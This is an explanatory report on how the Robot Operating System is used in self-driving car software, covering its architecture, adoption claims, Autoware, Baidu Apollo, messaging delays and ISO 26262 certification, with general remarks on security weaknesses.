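# Why self-driving software is so often built on ROS, and what that means for security

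## What ROS does in a self-driving car

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is open-source software that carries data between the separate programs inside a robot. Two doctoral students at Stanford, Eric Berger and Keenan Wyrobek, started it because their colleagues kept getting stuck outside their own speciality. A good programmer might not understand the hardware, and someone with a new way of planning paths might not know enough computer vision to try it out. Berger and Wyrobek wanted a base that others could build on. Developers have since used ROS in drones, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station and self-driving cars. Not all self-driving cars use it, and the Chinese company Baidu stopped using ROS in its driving software, Apollo, in 2019.

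ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a collection of code libraries, tools and ready-made packages. Despite its name, it runs on top of an operating system, usually Linux, which shares out the computer's processor, memory and devices among programs.

### The driving stack and its middleware

A driving stack is the set of programs that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. Autoware is an open-source stack built on ROS. *Architecture 1.0*, in the Autoware documentation, divides it into seven parts: sensing, a map, localisation (where the car is), perception (what is around it), planning (where it should go next), control (how to follow that plan) and a vehicle interface, which connects the software to the car's own electronics. The Autoware Foundation released version 2.0 in November 2026 with new planners that use machine learning, but the layered, rule-based design is still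 the default.

Developers don't have to split the work up this way. Macenski, Foote and colleagues, who develop the software, acknowledge in *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) that for any single, well-defined problem, one purpose-built program can run more efficiently than a collection of small ones. They prefer the collection because engineers can reuse and test the pieces separately, contain a fault in one of them, and divide the work among specialists. The pieces also run at different speeds. A camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) deliver data at different rates, and the control program may have to send commands faster than either.

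Moving data between separate modules reduces computing performance. *Architecture design*, in the Autoware documentation, acknowledges this but argues that a driving system needs predictable delays more than it needs the shortest possible ones. That seems right, but engineers still have to make the delays predictable, and Macenski and colleagues concede that this is harder when messages don't arrive at fixed times.

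Once the work is split among several programs, those programs have to exchange data. Without a common method, every two teams whose programs communicate would have to agree on how to open a connection, how to lay out the data and what happens when one side restarts. Middleware is software that carries data between the programs of a larger system and handles these details the same way for all of them.

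Macenski and colleagues divide ROS into three layers. The communication layer, which they nickname the plumbing, is the middleware that carries messages between programs. A layer of algorithms provides ready-made code for common robot tasks such as perception, planning and mapping an area while moving through it. The developer tools start and configure programs, display and record sensor data, and simulate the robot. Many people use "ROS" to mean all three layers, so saying that a car "uses ROS" may mean only that its programs exchange messages through the communication layer, or that it also runs a large amount of other people's code.

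### Nodes, topics and messages

The basic unit of a ROS system is the node, which is a program or part of one. According to *Nodes*, in the ROS 2 documentation, each node should do one logical thing and can exchange data with other nodes in the same process, in a different process or on a different computer.

Most of that exchange goes through topics. A topic is a named channel where some nodes publish messages and others subscribe to receive them, a pattern called publish-subscribe. Any number of nodes can publish on a topic, and every subscriber receives all their messages. This pattern is anonymous in ROS, meaning that a receiving node's code normally ignores which node sent a message, though in ROS 2 it can look this up. *Topics*, in the ROS 2 documentation, presents this anonymity as a strength because developers can swap one node for another without changing the rest. The standard recording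 tool records a topic by subscribing to it, without disturbing the other nodes. Another program on the same system could do the same unless some further mechanism prevents it.

Every topic has a message type, which sets the names of a message's fields and the kind of value each can hold. The type for an inertial sensor, for example, includes three numbers for the speed of rotation, in radians per second. ROS enforces the kind of value, so a node cannot put text in a number field, but no automatic check ensures that the value is true or in the right units. A message is therefore still valid if it gives the rotation in degrees or reports a pedestrian who does not exist.

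Topics suit continuous streams. For other exchanges ROS has services and actions:

- A service is a request that gets one quick reply. Autoware uses a service to switch the vehicle between manual and autonomous driving. Only one node should answer under a given service name; if two do, ROS 2 leaves it undefined which of them receives a request, as *Services*, in the ROS 2 documentation, warns.
- An action is a request for a longer task, such as driving to a given place. The requesting node sends a goal, gets progress reports and finally a result, and can cancel along the way.

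A parameter is a named setting of a node, such as the distance at which a planner begins to slow the car. Engineers can set parameters when a node starts and change them while it runs. According to *Parameters* in the ROS 2 documentation, each ROS 2 node by default offers services that let other programs list, read and change its parameters. Developers can optionally add a check that rejects unwanted changes. Other programs can therefore influence a node through its parameters as well as through the messages it reads.

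### ROS 1 and ROS 2

ROS has two generations, which differ most in the communication layer. Berger and Wyrobek took their project to Willow Garage, a robotics incubator, which published the first code in November 2007 and the first official distribution in March 2010. The Open Source Robotics Foundation took over maintenance in 2013. Its developers announced a redesign, ROS 2, the following year and released its first distribution in December 2017.

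ROS 1 depends on a central name server called the master. When a node starts, it registers its name and the topics it publishes or reads with the master. The master puts publishers and subscribers of the same topic in touch, and they then exchange messages directly, using a protocol specific to ROS. A central store alongside the master holds the parameters of all nodes. This simple design served laboratories well, but Macenski and colleagues point out that the master is a single point of failure, that data gets lost over poor wireless links, and that ROS 1 has no built-in security. Developers wrote a security extension, but it proved hard to maintain.

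ROS 2 nodes find each other without a master, through a process called discovery. Each new node announces itself on the network, and the nodes already there reply with information about themselves. The developers adopted an existing open standard, the Data Distribution Service (DDS), for discovery and for carrying messages. DDS was already used in military, space and financial systems. They chose it over other messaging software, including ZeroMQ and RabbitMQ, for its wider range of features. These include discovery without a central server and a security standard, DDS Security, which ROS 2 offers as an option.

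The developers of ROS 2 put an interface between it and DDS so that users can change the transport without rewriting any nodes. In 2022 every officially supported option was a vendor's version of DDS. *Different ROS 2 middleware vendors*, in the ROS 2 documentation, now also lists Zenoh, a different protocol, as fully supported from the Kilted Kaiju release onwards, though a DDS product called Fast DDS remains the default. Knowing that a car runs ROS 2 is therefore not enough to tell which protocol its nodes use. A weakness in DDS affects most ROS 2 systems, and one in Fast DDS affects those that kept the default, but neither is a weakness in ROS 2 itself.

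The ROS project's management committee (PMC) voted to retire the last release of ROS 1, Noetic Ninjemys, on 31 May 2025, and notified users in *ROS Noetic End-of-Life*. The project has issued no security updates or bug fixes for it since that date. In September 2024, by the project's own count, ROS 2 made up almost 80% of downloads, so about a fifth were still of ROS 1, which had less than a year of support left. Downloads are a loose measure of use because they don't show how many vehicles run the software, or for how long. The current release of ROS 2, Lyrical Luth, is the twelfth. It came out on 22 May 2026 and will be supported until May 2031, according to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*.

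### An example car

This report uses an imaginary car to show how data moves through self-driving software and, later, how an attack might spread. The car's design follows Autoware's but leaves out most of the detail, with only eight nodes and seven topics.

| Node | Topics it reads | Topic it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar driver | none (reads the sensor) | point cloud |
| Camera driver | none (reads the cameras) | images |
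| Localisation | point cloud, vehicle status | pose |
| Perception | point cloud, images, pose | objects |
| Planning | objects, pose | trajectory |
| Control | trajectory, pose, vehicle status | control command |
| Vehicle interface | control command | vehicle status |
| Data logger | all seven | none |

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The lidar sweeps the street, and some of its pulses bounce off the pedestrian. The lidar driver converts the raw measurements into a point cloud, which is a list of positions in three dimensions, and publishes it. At this stage the pedestrian is a few dozen points among many thousands, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

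Three nodes receive the scan. The data logger writes it to disk. The localisation node compares it with a stored map to work out the car's pose (its position and heading). The perception node picks out the cluster of points, matches it with the camera images, and publishes an entry on the objects topic for a pedestrian at that location who is probably about to cross.

The planning node reads the objects and the pose. It had been publishing a trajectory that ran straight on at 50 km/h, and it now publishes one that stops short of the pedestrian. *Planning*, in the Autoware documentation, defines a trajectory as a sequence of points, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration. The control node compares the new trajectory with the car's actual pose and speed to calculate what the car must do at this instant. It produces a control command containing an angle for the front wheels, a target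 speed and a target acceleration, which in this case is negative.

Autoware's control node sends such a command 33 times a second, according to the Autoware documentation's */control/command/control_cmd*. At 50 km/h the car travels just over 40 centimetres between commands. The same specification assumes that earlier nodes have already fully planned how the car will speed up or slow down, so the receiver only has to approach the target smoothly.

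In the example car, the vehicle interface receives the control node's command. Some vehicles accept a target speed or acceleration directly. For others, the software has to translate the command. *Vehicle interface*, in the Autoware documentation, describes one way to do this, using a table that gives the pedal position needed to produce a given deceleration at a given speed. The vehicle interface then passes the brake value to the car's electronics, often over a CAN bus (Controller Area Network, the wiring that links the electronic units of most cars). At that point the message has left ROS. The brakes engage, and the vehicle interface publishes the car's new speed and steering angle as vehicle status, which the control node uses to correct its next command.

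A real stack, such as Autoware, is more complicated than the example car's. Each of Autoware's components runs as one or more nodes, planning also uses traffic lights and a map, and a gate between the controllers and the vehicle interface handles the outgoing commands. The control component also includes an automatic emergency brake, which uses the detected objects and obstacles directly instead of relying on the trajectory alone. The example car has no such second check, so its brakes depend on a single chain of nodes, each acting on what the previous one published.

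Each topic in the table has exactly one intended writer, but the car's designer made that choice and publish-subscribe does not enforce it. The data logger, for example, only reads, and if it crashed, the engineers would lose a recording and the passengers would notice nothing. Yet it is a node like the other seven, and the messaging pattern alone would not stop it from publishing a control command.

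### Four security terms

Authentication checks that a program or person is who it claims to be, for example that the node announcing itself as the planner really is the planner. Access control sets what each participant may do once the system has identified it. In the example car, a sensible rule would let the logger read all seven topics and write to none. Encryption makes data unreadable without the right key, so an eavesdropper on the car's network cannot view the camera images.

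The attack surface is every point where an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. In the example car, it includes the sensors, the network between the computers, the seven topics, the parameter services of every node, and the code of each program and every library it uses. A car in commercial service usually also has an outside connection through which an operator sends it routes. Autoware defines an interface for this connection, but *Autoware interface design*, in the Autoware documentation, lists security among the things the interface does not cover, so users have to protect it by other means.

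## How much self-driving software runs on ROS

*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on self-driving safety and security, calls ROS "by far the most commonly used platform for autonomous vehicles". If this is right, a weakness in ROS could affect most self-driving cars. The survey cites two papers for the claim, but neither measures what software road vehicles run. The claim is plausible for university research, but much harder to support for cars that carry paying passengers.

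### Where the claim comes from

The older of the two papers, by Morgan Quigley and colleagues, presented ROS at a robotics workshop in 2009. That was a year before the first official ROS distribution and eight years before Baidu started Apollo, so the paper cannot show what self-driving cars were running in 2024.

The other is the 2022 article by Macenski and colleagues on the design of ROS 2. Its five case studies cover a four-legged robot, marine robots, drones, a NASA lunar rover and warehouse robots, but no cars. Self-driving cars come up only in passing, for example where the article mentions that the company Apex.AI had its ROS 2-based vehicle software certified. Macenski and colleagues conclude that ROS has become "the major robotics SDK" (software development kit), but the claim is about robots in general. They chose their cases to show a wide range of uses, so the cases can't establish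 ROS's market share even among robots.

A vehicle can be said to "use ROS" even if its core functions don't depend on it, as two of the cases show. Mission Robotics, which makes the marine robots, built its core on-board software directly on DDS and offers ROS 2 as an interface for customers to attach their own sensors. For the lunar rover, NASA planned to use ROS 2 on Earth, in the simulator and in the tools that process the rover's images, while a different NASA system handled the rover's hardware interfaces. A list of ROS users would include both, and it could also include a car company that replays sensor recordings with ROS tools in the office but runs different software on the road.

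*Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) made the claim before Curran and colleagues did. It says that "most existing autonomous driving solutions utilize the ROS" and cites only the same 2009 workshop paper as support. Liangkai Liu co-wrote both surveys, so they are not independent.

Liu and colleagues also weaken their own claim when they write that few independent open-source middlewares exist because companies treat middleware as core technology and prefer to supply it as part of a complete driving system. If so, the software that outsiders can inspect is a poor sample of what companies use, and researchers would find ROS so often partly because it is open to inspection.

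Curran and colleagues list ROS, ArduPilot, PX4, YARP, Cyber RT and OpenRTM-aist as examples of middleware for self-driving vehicles. ArduPilot and PX4 are best known as drone autopilots, and the YARP community works mainly on humanoid and legged robots, according to Macenski and colleagues. Of the listed alternatives to ROS, only Baidu's Cyber RT was designed specifically for self-driving. The list omits AUTOSAR, a family of software standards that carmakers and their suppliers develop together. Curran and colleagues don't present the list as complete, but it suggests that they were looking at the field from the robotics side.

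Klüner, Molz and colleagues (2024) call ROS 2 the de facto standard in robotics, but its adoption in cars is at an earlier stage. In *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles*, they compare it with four alternatives, including AUTOSAR's newer platform, and write that modern middlewares "have not yet reached market dominance in the automotive domain". In most of today's cars, they explain, each small computer performs one or a few functions and sends its data along routes that engineers fixed at the design stage. They report that researchers and organisations have suggested adopting ROS 2 in cars, and that Apex.AI offers the car industry a proprietary variant certified for safety-critical use.

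This doesn't flatly contradict Curran and colleagues, because most of the cars Klüner and colleagues have in mind don't drive themselves. But a carmaker adding self-driving to its existing models already has those computers and suppliers, so it has less reason than a university lab to start with ROS.

### What "most used" could mean

Neither survey says what it is counting. There are at least four possibilities:

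- **Research projects:** how many university and laboratory vehicles run ROS.
- **Open driving stacks:** how many of the stacks that anyone can download are built on ROS.
- **Companies:** how many firms use ROS to develop or prototype their vehicles.
- **Driverless service:** what share of driverless miles or passenger rides depends on ROS.

The claim that self-driving software is often built on ROS is most believable for research. ROS is free and already standard in robotics, and Autoware, which runs on it, began as a platform for researchers. In 2020, Liu and colleagues found that most available packages and tools for processing sensor data were still written for ROS 1 rather than ROS 2, which gave new projects a reason to use the older version.

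Still, neither survey counts projects, and plenty of research uses Apollo instead. *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving*, by Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues, uses Apollo 5.0 as the vehicle software but moves its control program from Linux to a smaller operating system to isolate it from the rest. Curran and colleagues themselves describe attacks that other researchers carried out on Apollo 7.0. Both versions run on Cyber RT. ROS may well be the "most commonly used" in research, but nobody has shown that it leads "by far".

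Open stacks are more evenly split between ROS and other software. Belluardo and colleagues describe Autoware and Apollo as two of the most popular open frameworks for autonomous driving. Autoware runs on ROS, but Apollo stopped using it in 2019. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) lists both among the industry's platforms, alongside closed products from NVIDIA and Elektrobit. It also lists OpenPilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software.

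### Autoware

Autoware is the best evidence that ROS matters outside the laboratory. Shinpei Kato, then an associate professor at Nagoya University, published it in 2015 as a development platform for researchers, and it ran on Linux and ROS from the start. Kato's company, Tier IV, has led Autoware's development since the company was founded that December. Tier IV gave all its rights in the software to the Autoware Foundation when the foundation was set up in December 2018. Anyone can download the code for free under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also lets companies build commercial products on it.

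The foundation has 80 members, according to the Japanese news report *自動運転ソフト「Autoware 2.0」公開 AI方式に対応、ティアフォーが開発主導* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The top "premium" tier has 23 members, including the chip designer Arm and Amazon's cloud business. Another 41 members are companies or government bodies, and 16 are universities or non-profits. The Japanese chipmaker Renesas joined the top tier in September 2026 and plans to offer Autoware's machine-learning software for its car chips.

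The foundation announced Autoware 2.0 on 2 November 2026. In the new design, one or more "generators" each propose a path for the car, and a "selector" checks the proposals and picks one. A generator can be a set of hand-written rules or a machine-learning model, so developers can compare the two in the same vehicle. Tier IV is working with three partners to bring 2.0 to market. Arm is developing a computing platform for it, Amazon is building the cloud services, and Red Hat is integrating it with its operating system for cars.

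Autoware still runs on ROS. The foundation distributes version 2.0 as ready-made software images for two ROS 2 releases, Humble and Jazzy. Both are older than Kilted Kaiju, the first release to support Zenoh fully, so a car running these images most likely sends its messages over DDS.

How many vehicles run Autoware is harder to say. Membership shows that a company is interested, but a company can join without putting any Autoware cars on the road. 日本時事新聞 points out that Tier IV, in its announcement, did not name any carmaker that would adopt version 2.0 or give a date for commercial products. The foundation has started to publish reference designs for low-speed shuttles, motorway driving assistance and city robotaxis. Each is supposed to separate the abilities developers have demonstrated from those that are still goals. If the foundation keeps to that, the designs could become a better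 guide to real use than the list of members.

### Why Apollo left ROS

Baidu launched Apollo in July 2017 and built its first versions on ROS. In their notes on the first release, Apollo's developers called ROS "the most popular solution". They didn't use it as it came, though. They started from Indigo, a release of ROS 1, and made three changes:

- They decentralised it, to reduce its dependence on ROS 1's central master.
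- They added shared memory, which lets one program write a large message, such as a camera image, where another program on the same computer can read it directly.
- They added support for Protobuf, Google's format for structured data.

Baidu had already replaced parts of the ROS communication layer while Apollo still counted as a ROS project. According to Belluardo and colleagues, Apollo used this customised ROS up to version 3.0. Version 3.5 replaced it with Cyber RT, which Baidu developed itself.

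Apollo's *F.A.Q.* says the project could not keep supporting ROS while working towards "a more holistic platform that meets automotive standards". It says self-driving needs a centralised computing model that can run many tasks at once, with short delays and large volumes of data. It also says Apollo needed more robust software because it was moving from development to products, with "volume deployments in the real world".

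ROS 1 and Cyber RT schedule work differently, which helps explain the performance argument. In ROS 1, each node is normally a separate program, and Linux decides when each program gets the processor, without any information about driving. Cyber RT, as Apollo's developers describe it, works out the dependencies between the driving stack's modules, each of which has fixed inputs and outputs. When sensor data arrives, it creates small tasks and schedules them itself, based on priority and available computing resources. In principle, it can run the task of braking for a pedestrian before the task of drawing a map on the passenger's screen.

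Klüner and colleagues find a related problem in ROS 2. When several messages are waiting for a node, the standard scheduler works through them in turn, regardless of urgency. An important task can therefore wait behind an unimportant one, and engineers struggle to predict the longest possible delay. This independently supports Baidu's concern, though the system Baidu left was ROS 1. Its FAQ doesn't discuss ROS 2, which had been available for about a year when Cyber RT came out.

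Baidu's FAQ gives no measurements comparing Cyber RT with ROS and doesn't specify which automotive standards ROS failed to meet. Apex.AI's certified derivative suggests that standards alone don't rule out software based on ROS 2. Baidu may also have had a commercial reason to control a component on which its whole platform depends. The FAQ includes no such reason, so this is speculation, but it fits the remark by Liu and colleagues that companies regard middleware as core technology.

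Baidu does not list security among its reasons for leaving ROS 1. Its departure is evidence that one large developer found ROS 1 unsuitable for products, but gives little indication of whether Baidu thought it was vulnerable to attackers. Baidu also kept the general design. Cyber RT still uses publish-subscribe, with topics renamed "channels", and by default it sends messages between computers over RTPS, the network protocol underneath DDS.

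### Apollo's bridge back to ROS

Apollo has since added integration with ROS, but it has not gone back to being built on it. Baidu launched version 10.0 on 4 December 2024, and *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development* (Gabriella, 2024) reports that this version integrates with the ROS software ecosystem to make existing software cheaper to reuse. The 10.0 release notes, reproduced in Apollo's *Release 11.0*, give the same reason. The notes for 11.0 itself don't mention ROS.

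Apollo's *Cyber RT Communication with ROS* describes a program called a bridge, which connects Apollo to ROS. Suppose a team wants to use Apollo in the example car but already has a lidar driver written for ROS 2. The driver publishes each point cloud on a ROS topic, as before. The bridge subscribes to that topic, converts the message into Apollo's format and publishes it on an Apollo channel, where Apollo's perception module reads it. Apollo supplies converters for lidar, satellite positioning and localisation. Developers can write others, including ones that combine up to four messages.

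Six years after leaving ROS, Baidu still found enough useful ROS software in circulation to build a bridge between ROS and its own system. It chose a bridge because the two systems' interfaces are incompatible and moving software from one to the other would be expensive.

The bridge also makes it harder to count the cars that use ROS. The car with the ROS lidar driver runs Apollo and sends most of its messages through Cyber RT, but its perception depends on a ROS node. A survey that listed one middleware per car would record it as a Cyber RT vehicle. An attacker who could publish false point clouds on the ROS side could still get them into Apollo, unless something checked them on the way.

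### What robotaxi companies run

Apollo is unusual because outsiders can read its code and its developers have explained their choice. The surveys provide nothing similar for Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, BMW or the former robotaxi company Cruise. Liu and colleagues name Waymo, Tesla and Cruise among the companies investing heavily in self-driving, but their section on middleware links only one large vehicle developer, Baidu, to a particular product, and the corresponding section by Curran and colleagues links none.

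Liu and colleagues report that the software in the test fleets of Uber and Google, where Waymo began, divided the work among separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning. Such software needs a way to pass messages between modules, which could be ROS, a modified ROS, a commercial product or something the company wrote itself.

The surveys' claim about "autonomous vehicles" doesn't show whether any particular robotaxi runs on ROS. These companies may have published information that the surveys leave out, but even their own statements would need careful reading. A job advertisement that asks for experience with ROS shows that some team at the company uses it, perhaps only for simulation. A conference talk about a ROS prototype shows what the company ran at that time. In 2018, both kinds of evidence would have linked Apollo to ROS, but a year later its new releases no longer ran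 on it. A statement about the software in the vehicles now in service would settle the matter, but companies have little reason to volunteer one.

Baidu built prototypes with ROS but replaced it when it turned to products, citing the needs of large deployments as one reason. If other companies did the same, ROS would be common in their early work and rare in their passenger cars. But one company does not establish a pattern, and Tier IV is trying to bring ROS-based software to market. The software in Baidu's robotaxis may also differ from the version it publishes.

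The choice of measure matters so much because very few companies can provide most of the driverless service. In an invented example, 200 university groups each have one car that runs ROS and drives 1,000 miles a year, while a single robotaxi company has 1,000 cars that run its own middleware and each drive 50,000 miles a year.

| What is counted | With ROS | Without ROS | Share with ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
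| Organisations | 200 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Cars | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Miles a year | 200,000 | 50 million | 0.4% |

A survey of organisations would correctly find that ROS was by far the most common platform, but a passenger would be wrong to conclude that the robotaxi at the kerb probably ran ROS. If the robotaxi company did use ROS, all three shares would be 100%. Counting more university projects would barely change the share of miles, which depends almost entirely on that company's software.

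## Why developers build self-driving software on ROS

Building on ROS saves work because a team starting from nothing would have to write sensor drivers, a message system, a recorder and a simulator before it could test a new idea about driving, and ROS supplies most of these free. The best-documented savings are for other kinds of robot, in case studies by Macenski and colleagues. Ghost Robotics, which makes a four-legged robot, had 23 employees in August 2021 and competitors about ten times its size. One of its engineers said the company didn't "have to waste time making what ROS 2 already does," and it still brought its robot to customers after about 30 engineer-years of work.

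### What a team gets for free

Developers build on ROS 2 partly because its licence lets a company sell a modified version without publishing its changes. The licence is Apache 2.0, which Autoware also uses, and most add-on packages have the same licence or a similar one.

Standard message types save work when the hardware changes. ROS has a common type for point clouds, and drivers for lidars from different manufacturers can all publish it. If the engineers of the example car replace its lidar, they install the new driver and have it publish to the same topic. They may have to retune the perception node for a sensor with more or fewer beams, but they don't have to rewrite its code for reading the data. Mission Robotics, the maker of marine robots, added a stereo camera to a customer's vessel this way, using an existing ROS 2 driver. At least three of its customers said that support for ROS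 2 had influenced their decision to buy.

Ready-made ROS packages include more than device drivers. For example, a group that studies perception can use Autoware's localisation, planning and control software and test its own detector in a complete self-driving car.

Recording helps engineers investigate problems that occur on the road. Suppose the example car brakes late for a pedestrian. Its data logger has stored every topic, so the engineers can change the perception code and test it at their desks by replaying the same point clouds and images as often as they like. Auterion, a drone company in the same case studies, relies on such recordings because it can't recreate the wind of a particular flight.

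Engineers can also watch a topic live. During a test drive, they can subscribe to the objects topic and see whether the pedestrian appeared there late or the planner reacted late, without changing either node.

Simulation saves the most work in the case studies, though the savings are the users' own estimates. In 2021, Auterion flew about 22,000 hours in Gazebo, the simulator that accompanies ROS, and estimated that this replaced the work of 12 full-time engineers. NASA's lunar rover team reused 284,500 lines of Gazebo's code and built its simulator in 266 work-months, compared with an estimated 2,456 to write it from scratch. That estimate assumes NASA would otherwise have written all of that code itself, which seems unlikely.

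Training probably matters too, though its effect is harder to measure. Both ROS and Autoware began at universities, and a company that hires graduates who already know ROS has less to teach them.

### Why leaving is expensive

Shared message types make each new ROS package more useful. If ten lidar models and twenty perception programs each had their own data format, connecting every lidar to every program would take 200 converters. With one shared format, each lidar and each program would need only one converter, for a total of 30. The maker of an eleventh lidar could then support all twenty programs by writing a single driver, which would give the next team another reason to choose ROS.

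A team that leaves ROS must convert or replace its drivers, display tools and archive of recorded drives. It also loses easy access to new software that others write for ROS. Baidu had the resources to leave, but even it later built a software bridge back to ROS.

Moving from ROS 1 to ROS 2 is a smaller step, but it has still taken years. Apex.AI, in *ROS 2 on Self-driving Cars* (2019), expected most ROS 1 users to switch within a year. More than five years later, ROS 1 still made up about a fifth of ROS downloads.

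The share has since fallen. Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* puts ROS 2 at 91.2% of package downloads in October 2025. Downloads in 2025 totaled 984 million, 85% more than in 2024, even though most of the data for July is missing. The number of available packages rose 9% to 34,614.

These figures cover every kind of robot, and they overstate the growth in users. ROS 2 downloads in October were nearly four times those of a year earlier, while the number of internet addresses downloading ROS packages rose by 56%, to 1.3 million. Part of the difference probably comes from automated build systems that repeatedly fetch the same packages.

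ROS 1 lost share mainly because ROS 2 grew. ROS 1 downloads fell only 5%, from 12.2 million in October 2024 to 11.6 million in October 2025, five months after support for ROS 1 ended.

### Slow messages

Klüner and colleagues conclude that ROS 2 mainly provides features for development and testing, while AUTOSAR Adaptive, the car industry's newer platform, provides more for deployment. Speed, among other things, matters more once a car leaves the test track.

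A large sensor message is converted several times between two ROS 2 nodes. The driver first puts the sensor's data into a ROS message. DDS then turns the message into a string of bytes (serialisation), transports it and rebuilds the message on the other side. The receiving node often converts the message again, into the format its algorithm uses. Each step takes processor time, and several copy the data.

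Sending small messages between nodes adds little delay. Macenski and colleagues tested ROS 2 in September 2021 with one publisher and one subscriber, sending 1,000 messages a second. Between separate processes, delays stayed below a millisecond for messages up to 1 MB but reached 7.85 milliseconds at 8 MB, where the rate dropped to 213 messages a second. An uncompressed colour image of 1920 by 1200 pixels is about 7 MB. Placing both nodes in one process avoids most of the delay, because the sender can pass the receiver the data's memory address, but a crash in one node can then crash the other.

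Delays in a complete car are far longer. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured them on a vehicle with seven cameras and a 64-channel lidar, running a March 2024 release of Autoware. On average, 522 milliseconds passed between the arrival of sensor data and a driving decision, and ROS 2 communication accounted for 369 of them.

| Stage | Average delay (ms) | Of which communication (ms) | Share |
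|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 | 76 | 84% |
| Localisation | 31 | 12 | 39% |
| Perception | 281 | 169 | 60% |
| Planning | 119 | 112 | 94% |
| Total | 522 | 369 | 71% |

A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in 522 milliseconds. It would travel nearly 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, the longest delay that He and Shi recorded. Neither delay includes the time the brakes need.

Copying can't explain all of this communication time. Planning has the highest share of communication, yet a trajectory is a small message, and small messages took less than a millisecond in the 2021 test. Messages may spend some of the time waiting for a busy processor to run the receiving node, which would fit the scheduling problem that Klüner and colleagues describe. If so, faster transport alone would help less than the table suggests.

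He and Shi propose Sensor-in-Memory (SIM), a transport for nodes on the same computer. Each sensor gets two buffers in shared memory, laid out in the format the algorithms already use. The driver fills one buffer while other nodes read from the second, then swaps the two. A slow reader misses some frames but always gets the newest complete one.

On a small embedded computer, camera images reached one reader in an average of 0.25 milliseconds through SIM, 3.4 through Fast DDS and 4.0 through Zenoh. With ten readers, the averages were 0.7, 7.2 and 10.5 milliseconds, although SIM put more load on the system's scheduler.

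In the car, He and Shi switched only localisation to SIM. The lidar delivers about ten scans a second, but preparing a scan and locating the car took 122 milliseconds, so the software fell behind and produced only 7.5 positions a second. With SIM it produced 9.5. From the measured communication delays, they project that using SIM throughout would cut the average delay from 522 to 290 milliseconds and save about 4 metres of stopping distance at 64 km/h, assuming that SIM would remove most of the communication delays.

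Faster transport can also weaken protection. SIM's sensor data bypasses DDS, so DDS Security would not cover it. SIM's optional checksum is meant to catch accidental corruption, and an attacker who can write a false frame could calculate a matching checksum.

### Safety certification

The other big cost is proving that the software is safe enough for a production car. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means preventing harm when electronics or software malfunction. It grades risks by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Wong points out in *Using the Robot Operating System for Automotive Applications* that the middleware and the application must be certified as well as the operating system.

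Open ROS 2 was not written to meet ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. In *How Apex.AI Certified ROS 2 According to ISO 26262 ASIL-D*, Pangercic (2021) lists what his company found missing, including formal safety requirements and a safety analysis. He also says that ROS 2 had no static code analysis (automatic checks of code without running it). That seems too harsh, at least by the following year, when Macenski and colleagues counted 13 such tools and more than 32,000 tests. But ordinary quality checks alone don't meet ISO 26262.

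Timing was a large part of the problem. A ROS 2 program may request more memory while it runs, and the wait for that memory varies. One part of a program may also have to wait for another to release a shared resource. Either wait could delay a braking command. Apex.AI wrote a tool to find these cases and removed them from the code that runs while the vehicle is driving.

The company also had to show that its tests exercised every statement, branch and condition in the code. For example, if a rule tells the car to brake when an obstacle is close *and* the car is moving, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. That takes three cases: both true, only the first true and only the second true. Reaching full coverage took about 3,000 new tests on top of the existing 1,500. Writing out the requirements also exposed faults, including a function that didn't return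 immediately, as it was supposed to, when told to wait for zero or negative time.

This work covered 24 packages with about 65,000 lines of code, a small part of a driving stack. Pangercic says it took 14 person-years and cost more than $5 million. That helps explain why a university group would never attempt it and why a carmaker might prefer to buy middleware that is already certified.

### What Apex.AI certified

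The German testing body TÜV NORD certified Apex.AI's software to ASIL D in 2021 (Robotics and Automation News, 2021). The certificate applies to Apex.AI's own version, which the company describes on the Open Source Robotics Alliance's site as "a fork of ROS 2", meaning a separately developed copy. The original ROS 2 that developers download is uncertified. Becker (2021), the company's chief executive, shows the certified version running on QNX for Safety, a commercial operating system, instead of Linux.

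TÜV NORD assessed the software as a "safety element out of context", a component that its maker develops without a particular vehicle in mind. A carmaker still has to show that the component suits its car and that everything built on top of it is safe.

Apex.AI overstated the benefit of certification when, shortly before the approval, it told ROS developers in *ROS 2 ISO 26262 Certification and Thank You* (2021) that certification would eliminate the "only real argument against using ROS in production". Certifying a fork does not help teams that use the original. Functional safety also concerns malfunctions, so an ASIL D certificate is not evidence that the software can withstand an attacker.

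Apex.AI has since renamed its fork Apex.Grace. A separate product, Apex.Ida, can replace the usual DDS layer, and the company now sells the two together as Apex.OS. According to Apex.AI's *ROS 1 End-of-Life* (2025), programs written for ROS 2 need few changes to run on Apex.Grace, so a team can build its prototype on free software and pay for the certified version later. A car that runs Apex.Grace still has software derived from ROS, but a flaw in Fast DDS may not affect it. It also depends on Apex.AI to carry over security fixes from ROS 2.

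That 2025 post still lists Apex.Grace at ASIL D. The company currently offers Apex.OS Cert, the safety edition of the combined product, at ASIL B, two levels lower. These ratings are for different products, so the older certificate may still be valid, but a buyer would want to check which rating applies to the code in the car.

Apex.AI has customers in the car industry, but their announcements contain little information about driverless cars. MOIA (2023), Volkswagen's ride-pooling company, chose Apex.AI's software for the system that looks after passengers in its self-driving van, not for driving it. In January 2026 the Korean supplier HL Klemove selected Apex.AI for motorway and parking assistance "with production intent", according to *Apex.AI Chosen as Strategic Middleware Software Partner* (2026). That goes beyond prototypes, but a human driver normally remains responsible when using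 such features.

### Why any node may listen or speak

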